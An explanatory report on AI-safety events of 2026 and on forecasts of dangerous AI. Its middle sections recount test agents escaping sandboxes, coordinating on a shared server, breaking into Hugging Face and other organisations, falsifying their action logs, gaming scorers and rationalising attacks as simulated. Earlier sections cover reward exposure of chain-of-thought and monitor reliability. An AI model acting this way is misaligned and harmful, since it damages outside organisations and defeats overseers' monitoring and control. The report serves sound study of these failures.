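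In the first version of the update, Anthropic wrote that it had an achievable path to keeping risks low. Three days later, it narrowed this claim to an achievable path to significant improvement on at least the kinds of misalignment it had already found in Mythos Preview.

Redwood doesn't think the errors are typical of Anthropic's safety work. It acknowledges that Anthropic's case for the model's safety didn't depend much on the chain of thought, and it expects the company to be more careful with the parts that matter more. It also praises Anthropic for reporting the errors, and OpenAI for seemingly having kept its models' reasoning out of training. It bases its praise for OpenAI partly on how openly the company's models describe plans to misbehave and partly on what it has heard about the company's efforts. That isn't a proper audit, and a company that checks or publishes less would also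 seem to have fewer errors.

### Did the exposure change the models?

The reward code's access to the reasoning would do no harm if the code ignored it. A commenter argued that it probably did, because a spreadsheet task is either complete or not, whatever the model was thinking. Someone replied that graders often judge more than completion, and would naturally mark down a model that said it was going to cheat. Anthropic's update supports the reply. In some cases the reasoning went to preference models, which score a response by how good it seems, and the company accepts that this "would have applied some supervision" to the reasoning. Anthropic doesn't know whether this significantly affected Mythos Preview.

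Some test results are what one would expect if the error had made the models' reasoning less open. In SHADE-Arena, researchers tell a model to carry out a harmful side task along with its main task, without being detected by a second model that monitors it. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic does not list among the models with the error, mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time. Opus 4.6 did so only 26% of the time.

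But Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.5 in many other ways, and in February Anthropic offered another explanation for why its newer models don't reliably mention side tasks. Anthropic starts training them partly on reasoning written by older models. The newer models also sometimes write text resembling private reasoning in their answers to users, where the reward can legitimately affect it. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt believes that training has made Claude models less open in their reasoning than OpenAI's, but that the accidental exposure wasn't the main cause.

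*excerpts and notes on mythos model card* describes a test in which Mythos Preview had to continue work that already contained small acts of research sabotage. When it went along with the sabotage, its actions conflicted with its reasoning much more often than those of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did. The error affected all three models, so it can't easily explain the difference unless Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had much less exposure to it.

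Anthropic's test for hidden codes is more reassuring. The company took 11,000 maths solutions by Opus 4.6 and had another model paraphrase the reasoning, which would erase any code hidden in the wording. It then trained one copy of the model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases. Both did about equally well on a maths competition, so the original wording probably contained no useful hidden information. But a model can also leave something out of its reasoning without using a code, which this test does not cover. None of the affected environments that Anthropic names was mainly about maths. The company also tested a version of Opus 4.6 from before the end of training, while the smaller error occurred mostly towards the end.

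Comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7 is the nearest thing to comparing a model with and without the error. Opus 4.8's reasoning was exposed much less, but a commenter citing its system card says the two models did not differ significantly in how well they hid side tasks. This is some evidence that the error had done little harm, though it would be stronger if each Claude model learned to reason from scratch. Anthropic started the training of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview with reasoning from older models. If it did the same with Opus 4.8, the new model could have picked up habits that the error had produced in the old ones.

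To measure the harm properly, Anthropic would have to train a second Mythos Preview in the same way but without the error, which would be extremely expensive. Studying the existing model is cheaper, but some of the evidence comes from Anthropic's monitoring, which the error may have made less reliable. That monitoring found that Mythos Preview was dishonest about its excessive measures, or tried to make them harder to notice, in fewer than one in 500,000 responses. The company expects its monitors to catch misbehaviour partly because a model would discuss it in its reasoning. If the error made the reasoning less candid, the true figure is higher by an unknown amount.

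### A fault that looks like progress

The reversed sign in 2019 produced text that was obviously wrong. Exposing the reasoning to the reward caused no such obvious fault, because a model can fill in a spreadsheet just as well when its reasoning omits something. If the error had any effect, inspectors would probably have seen fewer worrying remarks in the reasoning and might have taken this for an improvement in the model.

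A safeguard that is rarely needed can stop working without anyone noticing unless someone tests it. NORAD guarded against this by constantly sending test messages, although in 1980 these helped cause a false alarm. Redwood's proposed test of the reward code would serve the same purpose, with much less danger if it went wrong.

The error could have caused a catastrophe only if a model had also done something very harmful that candid reasoning would have revealed and that every other check missed. Both Anthropic and Redwood think this was unlikely with the models of early 2026. Redwood worries about later models, because it believes the time in which such failures are "mostly embarrassing rather than catastrophic" is running out.

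If dangerous AI is decades away, there is plenty of time for two weeks of work on the procedures to address this error, now that people know about it. But Anthropic apparently released Opus 4.6 without noticing the larger breach of its policy against training on the reasoning, even though it had already found a smaller one.

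## AI agents that left their tests and reached real networks in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not asked them to do this and found out a week after the attack ended. Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of three organisations during similar tests. At both companies, people had made mistakes in setting up the tests, but the agents also took actions that those mistakes did not force them to take.

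### Notes on a shared server

The OpenAI test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks. In each one, an agent is given software with a known weakness and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the safeguards in its customers' versions and let some of them reason for far longer than its products allow. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. But agents sometimes need standard software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from a shared internal server that could reach the internet.

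The trouble began during ordinary training in May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents it couldn't open, according to OpenAI's technical report. After working on the problem for a long time, the agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server, and left a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By the end of the month, they were using the server as a message board and had found a way through it to the internet.

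OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this. An internal team saw some of the activity in late May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the server, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the response did not yet understand that agents were communicating with each other, or what this meant.

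Wiener warned in 1960 that an off switch is of little use to owners who don't know they should use it. OpenAI could have switched these agents off at any time in those six weeks.

### Cheating a check that didn't exist

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did next. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. Two of its staff and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. They took no payment, but OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The three had far too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

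On 8 July an agent with an unsolvable task found a new way to leave messages on the rebuilt server. More than fifty agents joined it within a few hours. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells.

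Impossible tasks seem to have caused much of this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 included 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. ExploitGym wasn't meant to include impossible tasks, but it is sometimes hard to tell in advance whether a weakness can be exploited.

Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. This would have been enough to pass, because OpenAI's scoring program checked only the flags. But some agents had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool this nonexistent check. They were interested in Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there.

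OpenAI says a primary cause of the attack was the agents' search for solutions online. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since many had already concluded that their tasks had no solution. METR's explanation fits better with the fact that the agents kept going after they had the flags. In either case, the attack did not improve their scores, whereas OpenAI's boat earned points by going in circles.

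The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might teach the others something. They also blocked each other's work and argued about tactics. Several refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Another hesitated because its instructions covered only the test target and not Hugging Face, but it went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorisation. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in.

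### Falsified records and candid reasoning

Some agents also learned to falsify the record of their own actions, making a command appear to have produced a result it hadn't. METR found this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases it noticed were small trials, although it could have missed better fakes. When the agents reasoned about this, they were concerned with the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That conflicts with METR's finding unless the graders and monitors use different records from the ones METR received.

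The agents described these plans openly in their chains of thought. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on the reasoning. Anthropic also tries not to, but had done so by accident. A monitor that read the reasoning could have caught the agents, but OpenAI didn't run its monitors on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably slightly optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring after learning what to look for.

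### What the agents reached, and how OpenAI found out

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. Over the next three days, the agents combined exposed credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software and ran their own commands on 41 of its servers. They copied four private collections of code and obtained some internal data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They also altered a private collection of code, but the change never reached Hugging Face's products.

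Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort real alarms from noise. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. By then the company had closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines and informed the authorities, but it did not know whose AI had attacked it. When its staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, the models' safety filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the requests, so the staff ran a freely available model on their own computers instead.

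OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. By then its agents were attacking OpenAI's internal network, and on 19 July they gained full control of a group of research computers. That day an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI's investigators to the agents. The investigators found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, only to learn that it had already cancelled two because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the name of OpenAI's server, so OpenAI's link to the attack would probably have come out anyway.

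### The errors and the choices

People at OpenAI made a configuration error when they connected supposedly isolated agents to one server with a shared login, believing that the server gave the agents no way out. The package server and Hugging Face's software also contained coding errors that nobody had discovered. And OpenAI gave the agents impossible tasks without having trained them well enough to recognise such tasks and stop.

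None of these errors involved telling an agent to attack anyone. A conventional program that can't open a file reports an error and stops, but these agents looked for another way in. They had probably learned to do so in training. In one training task, an agent had to set the time of a post on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to do this. The agent took control of its whole virtual machine and changed the time from there. It received a positive reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this sort of probing had become more common as the run went on, as had serious cases of agents sharing information through improvised channels. OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent and to collaborate, and in July the model did both in ways the company hadn't wanted.

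### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look through 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three organisations during tests built by an outside firm, Irregular. The models had to find a flag in a fictional company's network and were told they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, so they did not have to escape the test environment. A later search found a fourth incident, from January.

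The connection was open by mistake in every case, but the models responded differently:

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, and continued in all four runs after recognising that it was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Noted that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real, decided that it was in a simulation, and published a malicious software package |
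| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data and deleted some records. Mythos 5's package was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get into the company's database.

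Anthropic later withdrew its July judgement that these incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It had made that judgement because the models apparently believed that everything around them was simulated. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had tended to interpret the evidence in ways that justified continuing. The internal model's decision to stop also looks less impressive now, because it went on attacking in most reruns.

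A monitor that reads the model's reasoning might not have helped here. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, they also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so this incident gives clearer evidence of the model's own choices than one in which a wrong setting left the connection open.

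### Why the same mistake costs more with a better model

Leaving the internet connection open during tests mattered in 2026 because the models could use it. The same mistake in a 2019 test of GPT-2 would have had no effect, because GPT-2 could only continue a piece of text. Anthropic's models got into real networks with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. OpenAI's agents needed more skill because they had to find previously unreported flaws. A model without that skill would probably have stayed in the sandbox, even if people had made the same mistakes.

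Agents that share discoveries can be much more likely to complete a break-in than an agent working alone. Suppose, for illustration, that a break-in takes five steps and an agent has the same chance p of managing each one. A lone agent succeeds with probability p⁵. If fifty agents share every discovery, only one of them has to manage each step, so the group succeeds with probability (1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰)⁵.

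| Chance of managing each step | One agent | Fifty agents that share discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10 billion | about 1% |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | about 97% |
| 50% | about 3% | almost 100% |

A company that tested only lone agents of the first kind could leave the same hole open for years without an accident, and might take this as proof that its sandbox was secure. Real groups gain less from sharing than the table suggests, because copies of one model tend to fail at the same things. But METR thinks the agents on OpenAI's board did things that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone.

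In 2015, Dietterich and Horvitz worried about an unintelligent system with access to dangerous resources. OpenAI's agents obtained much of their access themselves, so a list of what their owners had connected them to would have left out much of what they could reach.

Factors other than ability also matter. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents could become over 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software used in its commercial products. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, two of Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Better models can therefore be safer in this respect, but 30% is far too high to rely on a model to avoid harm when a setting is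 wrong.

Companies will also have to recheck their settings more often if models improve faster, because a sandbox that contained last year's model may not contain the next one. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported in November that Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress, by earlier standards, in a single year.

### The case for calling it a security lapse

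These events also have a much less alarming interpretation. The companies told their models to hack, removed the safeguards that would have stopped them, gave some of them impossible tasks, and failed to isolate the tests from real networks. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as quoted by Fortune (2026). IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance. Hugging Face detected the attack and repaired the damage, and no OpenAI customer lost any data.

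The incidents were also rare. After finding the fourth, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its tests and training and found no other case of similar or worse severity. However, it relied on Claude for much of the reading, and its first search had missed a set of transcripts.

This reading is right about how the companies could have avoided the damage. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. But the reading doesn't explain all of the agents' behaviour, because the first OpenAI agent to attack the package server was trying to fill in a spreadsheet, not taking a hacking test.

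Detection did not always work either. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure, the two that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything. No one discovered the January incident until August, and Anthropic started looking only because OpenAI had gone public.

### Pauses and new rules

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work with the research model's family and locked away the weights, but six days later staff found another version still in use. The company also paused some training of models intended for release, for two weeks according to Nolan (2026). Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August.

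OpenAI's new rules require monitoring of the chain of thought whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, the staff on duty should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the staff who responded on 27 June would have had to justify letting the test continue. OpenAI is also changing what it rewards so that an agent can earn credit for recognising a broken task and stopping.

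Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside testers and did not use some riskier training environments for several weeks. It now runs a program that blocks attempts to leave a test before they take effect. Outside testers must check that the sandbox is closed and that the task has a solution. They must also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

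These measures address known mistakes, but others can easily get through, as they did at Anthropic. In April, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in over 10% of them. But human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings from the automatic checks as false alarms, and Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to the break-ins. In its big security effort that spring, the company also largely overlooked tests by outside firms, where the break-ins happened. METR has since agreed to investigate the incidents independently, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period in question.

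### What an existential threat would take

OpenAI temporarily lost control of its agents and regained it by stopping programs on its own computers. The company calls the incident a "warning shot" and accepts that loss of control is possible with current models. However, the agents would have had to go much further to threaten humanity.

The agents were running on OpenAI's machines, and the attack faded when a large share of the runs ended on 12 July. To outlast the test, they would first have had to copy the model's weights somewhere else and find enough computing power to run them. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, which shows that the agents could prepare ways back into a system. But getting back into a server is much easier than continuing to run without OpenAI.

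The agents would also have had to resist people. According to Greenblatt's summary, they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and one of the worst examples was a malicious code change with a misleading description. They showed some persistence despite human intervention when they rebuilt their message board after OpenAI wiped it. An agent that wanted badly enough to pass a test might see a shutdown as an obstacle, but resisting a determined shutdown would take abilities that these agents did not demonstrate.

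The agents would also have needed a way to do irreversible harm on an enormous scale. Stolen code and passwords fall far short of that. Agents would have to gain control of something like weapons or the systems that supply food and power, and keep that control long enough that people could not recover.

Official assessments of mid-2026 models are fairly reassuring about catastrophic risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. The review covers the danger from AI that speeds up AI research, not from hacking, and METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

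An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. It is hard to know how likely that is. In July, the agents crashed a server, set off alarms and left tens of thousands of messages for investigators to read. More capable agents might make fewer such mistakes.

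## Forecasts of when dangerous AI could arrive, from 2015 to 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could not have threatened humanity. Forecasts of when an AI system could threaten humanity have ranged from the following year to thousands of years away, and since 2015 they have mostly moved earlier.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before joining Baidu, the Chinese search company. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might be overpopulated "hundreds of years from now", he said, but nobody could do anything productive about it yet. He said evil AI might also be hundreds or thousands of years away, but that he didn't know.

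Ng thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms. Translation programs had trained on more matching English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people learn in a very different way. They probably do, since today's language models also train on vastly more text than any person reads. But these models translate well, so the difference turned out to be less of an obstacle than he expected.

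Ng's point about productive work was better than his critics tend to admit. In 2015 hardly anyone knew that language models would become the leading approach, and a safety researcher could easily have spent years on the wrong kind of system. Ng also didn't want to stop anyone from working on safety. When he repeated the comparison in March 2016, he said he didn't object to committees on the subject but didn't want to sit on one (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*).

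### Etzioni's survey

That same month, Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The title of Fellow is an honour for researchers with long records in the field. He asked them only when "we will achieve" superintelligence, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The association sent the question to 193 Fellows, and 80 (41%) replied. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results as percentages, from which the numbers of people can be calculated.

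| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni took this as evidence that few experts consider AI a threat to humanity, because he regarded anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked respondents whether AI was a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, and he was very worried.

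Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni's numbers agreed with an earlier survey that Bostrom had used, in which more than half of the researchers thought it would take more than 25 years to reach even a 50% chance of human-level AI. The earlier survey did ask about the consequences, and more than half of its respondents saw a substantial chance of a bad outcome. Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that Etzioni's headline could have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. "Inevitable" is a little strong for people who had only chosen a date, but Dafoe and Russell are right that a late date doesn't mean a small danger. Etzioni's survey couldn't support Ng's view either, because someone who expected superintelligence in 2042 had to give the same answer as someone who expected it in 2500.

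Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that scientists should judge statements about risk by data, and wrote that "time will tell" on the rest of the disagreement.

### Why a late date can require an early start

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell answered Ng with the example of a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. He argued that nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a solution, because they couldn't know in advance how long it would take. He also thought Ng's Mars comparison was misleading, because no one is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies were already spending enormous sums on making AI more capable. He thought a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe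 there.

Even before Ng's interview, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than most AI scientists expected. Like Dietterich and Horvitz a year later, it called for safety research to begin anyway. It argued that this research would probably take several decades.

### How Ng's argument changed

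In June 2023, after hundreds of prominent people had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, Ng (2023) wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he struggled to see how AI could cause human extinction. But he respected some of the signatories, felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind, and planned to speak to people who might explain how it could happen.

By January 2025 Ng's main argument was that "every year, our ability to control AI is improving." He said this in a debate at Davos with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, which RCR Wireless' *AGI at Davos* (2025) describes. He compared AI to aeroplanes, which engineers make safer by fixing what goes wrong. Bengio replied that models were already showing behaviour nobody had programmed, such as pretending to agree with users to avoid being shut down, and that no one knows how to control a machine as smart as a person. Ng answered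 that if someone can get an AI to show such behaviour, people will control it and stop it.

In February 2026, Ng said artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, was decades away, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. That is sooner than the "hundreds of years" he earlier gave for evil AI, though the two forecasts are of different events. The change in timescale still matters, because a parent could reasonably ignore a danger due in the 2300s but not one due in the 2050s.

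Andrew Ng has also become more critical of the people giving the warnings. In September 2026 he called fears of extinction "much more science fiction than science", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. He had told a US Senate forum the same thing in 2023, according to Constantin's *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026). In October he said that companies talk up the danger to get publicity, impress investors and persuade governments to block free competing models. He described the attack on Hugging Face as a set of "engineering problems to be solved", according to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026).

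The companies do have these incentives, but the incentives don't explain why researchers without a company to promote, such as Russell and Bengio, say similar things. Ng's comparison with aeroplanes is a stronger argument because it doesn't depend on a date, but it holds only if people survive each failure and learn from it before the next.

### What the forecasters were asked

Since 2016, several groups have asked experts, forecasters or the public for dates. AI Impacts, a research group, helped run a large survey of AI researchers in 2016 and repeated it in 2022 and 2023. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, excerpted in Nautilus, reports the 2016 result. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Anyone can enter a forecast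 on the website Metaculus.

The AI Futures Project is a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo and best known for a scenario called *AI 2027*. The table gives the personal views that he and the AI researcher Ege Erdil explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November (Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

| Date | Respondents | What has to happen | Median or probability |
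|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 AI researchers (AI Impacts) | The same | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers (AI Impacts) | The same | 2047 |
| 2023 | The same survey | Machines could fully take over every occupation | 2116 |
| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
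| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| July 2026 | About 1,800 Metaculus forecasters | "Weakly general" AI passes a set of tests on a screen | August 2028 |
| July 2026 | About 1,900 Metaculus forecasters | A general AI passes harder tests, one of which involves assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo (AI Futures) | AI is more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
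| November 2026 | Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Erdil | Full automation | 2040 |

Forecasts can depend more on how advanced AI is defined than on who answers. In the 2023 survey, the researchers gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation. These dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close together because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Perhaps people think of a single impressive machine when they read about tasks and of nurses and plumbers when they read about occupations. On Metaculus, the forecasts for two sets of tests differ by four years. Ng proposed another definition, the "Turing-AGI Test", in The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026).

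None of these definitions describes *dangerous* AI. A system could fail to assemble a model car and still be extremely good at breaking into computers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face years before most of the dates in the table. But an AI that passed every test might be harmless if people controlled it well.

The forecasts also change quickly in response to news, so they are a poor basis for confidence that dangerous AI is either near or far off. The median forecast for when AI could do every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, after the release of ChatGPT. In 2025 some people moved their forecasts later again. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) explains that models trained to reason had become much better at maths and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but not at practical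 jobs such as booking a flight. Many people thought this was changing by early 2026, when Anthropic's newer agents could do more by themselves. In November, Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reported on experts who think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

### About 40% by 2050

The institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The date of 2050 is only for the case in which that happens, so it is not the year by which the experts think AGI is as likely as not. A rough calculation gives:

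P(AGI by 2050) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by 2050, given AGI before 2100) ≈ 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance would have to reach 62.5%, which happens some time after 2050.

The result is approximate because the median answer to one question and the median answer to another may come from different people. Here is an invented panel of three:

| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Chance by 2050 |
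|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40% again, but the middle expert's actual view is 20%. With other numbers, the product could be too low instead. To find the panel's real median, the institute would have to multiply each person's answers together before taking the median.

Even a 20% chance would be far too high to compare with overpopulation on Mars. Despite their disagreement, Kokotajlo and Erdil both thought that a 20% chance of such AI before 2029 and a chance above 50% call for much the same response, namely a serious plan.

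### METR's time horizon

Surveys collect opinions, whereas METR, the organisation that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, measures what models can do. It gives them tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR fits a curve that amounts to this formula:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^k

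Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task would take a person, h is the 50% horizon, and k determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the time horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March cut recent values by up to 20%. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours that spring. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates, including one by the UK's AI Security Institute, put the recent doubling time nearer four months.

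A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. Models would reach that length around the start of 2027 if each doubling takes 89 days, or in early 2028 if each takes seven months. They would reach a year's work, about 2,000 hours, at the end of 2027 or in the spring of 2030, respectively. An older study, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, projected that agents might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade if trends held.

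These dates are less reliable than the arithmetic suggests. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and the trend has now passed that limit, even though January's update raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR also prefers software tasks because it is clear whether a program works, but much human work has no such test. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's first study said little about when AI could replace most workers, and was if anything evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. Later models improved faster than that study's long-run trend, but the objection about the kind of task still applies.

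The 50% in the definition matters too. Suppose that k is 1 and the horizon is 16 hours:

| Chance of success | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|
| 99% | about 10 minutes |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 1% | about 1,600 hours |

An employer who needs a system to be right 99 times in 100 could trust it only with tasks that take a person ten minutes. But an agent trying to break into a server may be able to fail 99 times and succeed once, and at that success rate the formula predicts it could manage a task that would take a person nine months. METR hasn't tested models on tasks that long, so the figure in the last row shouldn't be taken literally. Still, the difference between the two cases shows why AI might become dangerous some time before it is reliable enough to replace people.

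### AI that speeds up AI research

The forecasts for the next few years depend heavily on whether AI speeds up the research that improves it. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to decide what counted as leading.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on the company's main index of ability had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in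 computing power for training did not cause the speedup, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it.

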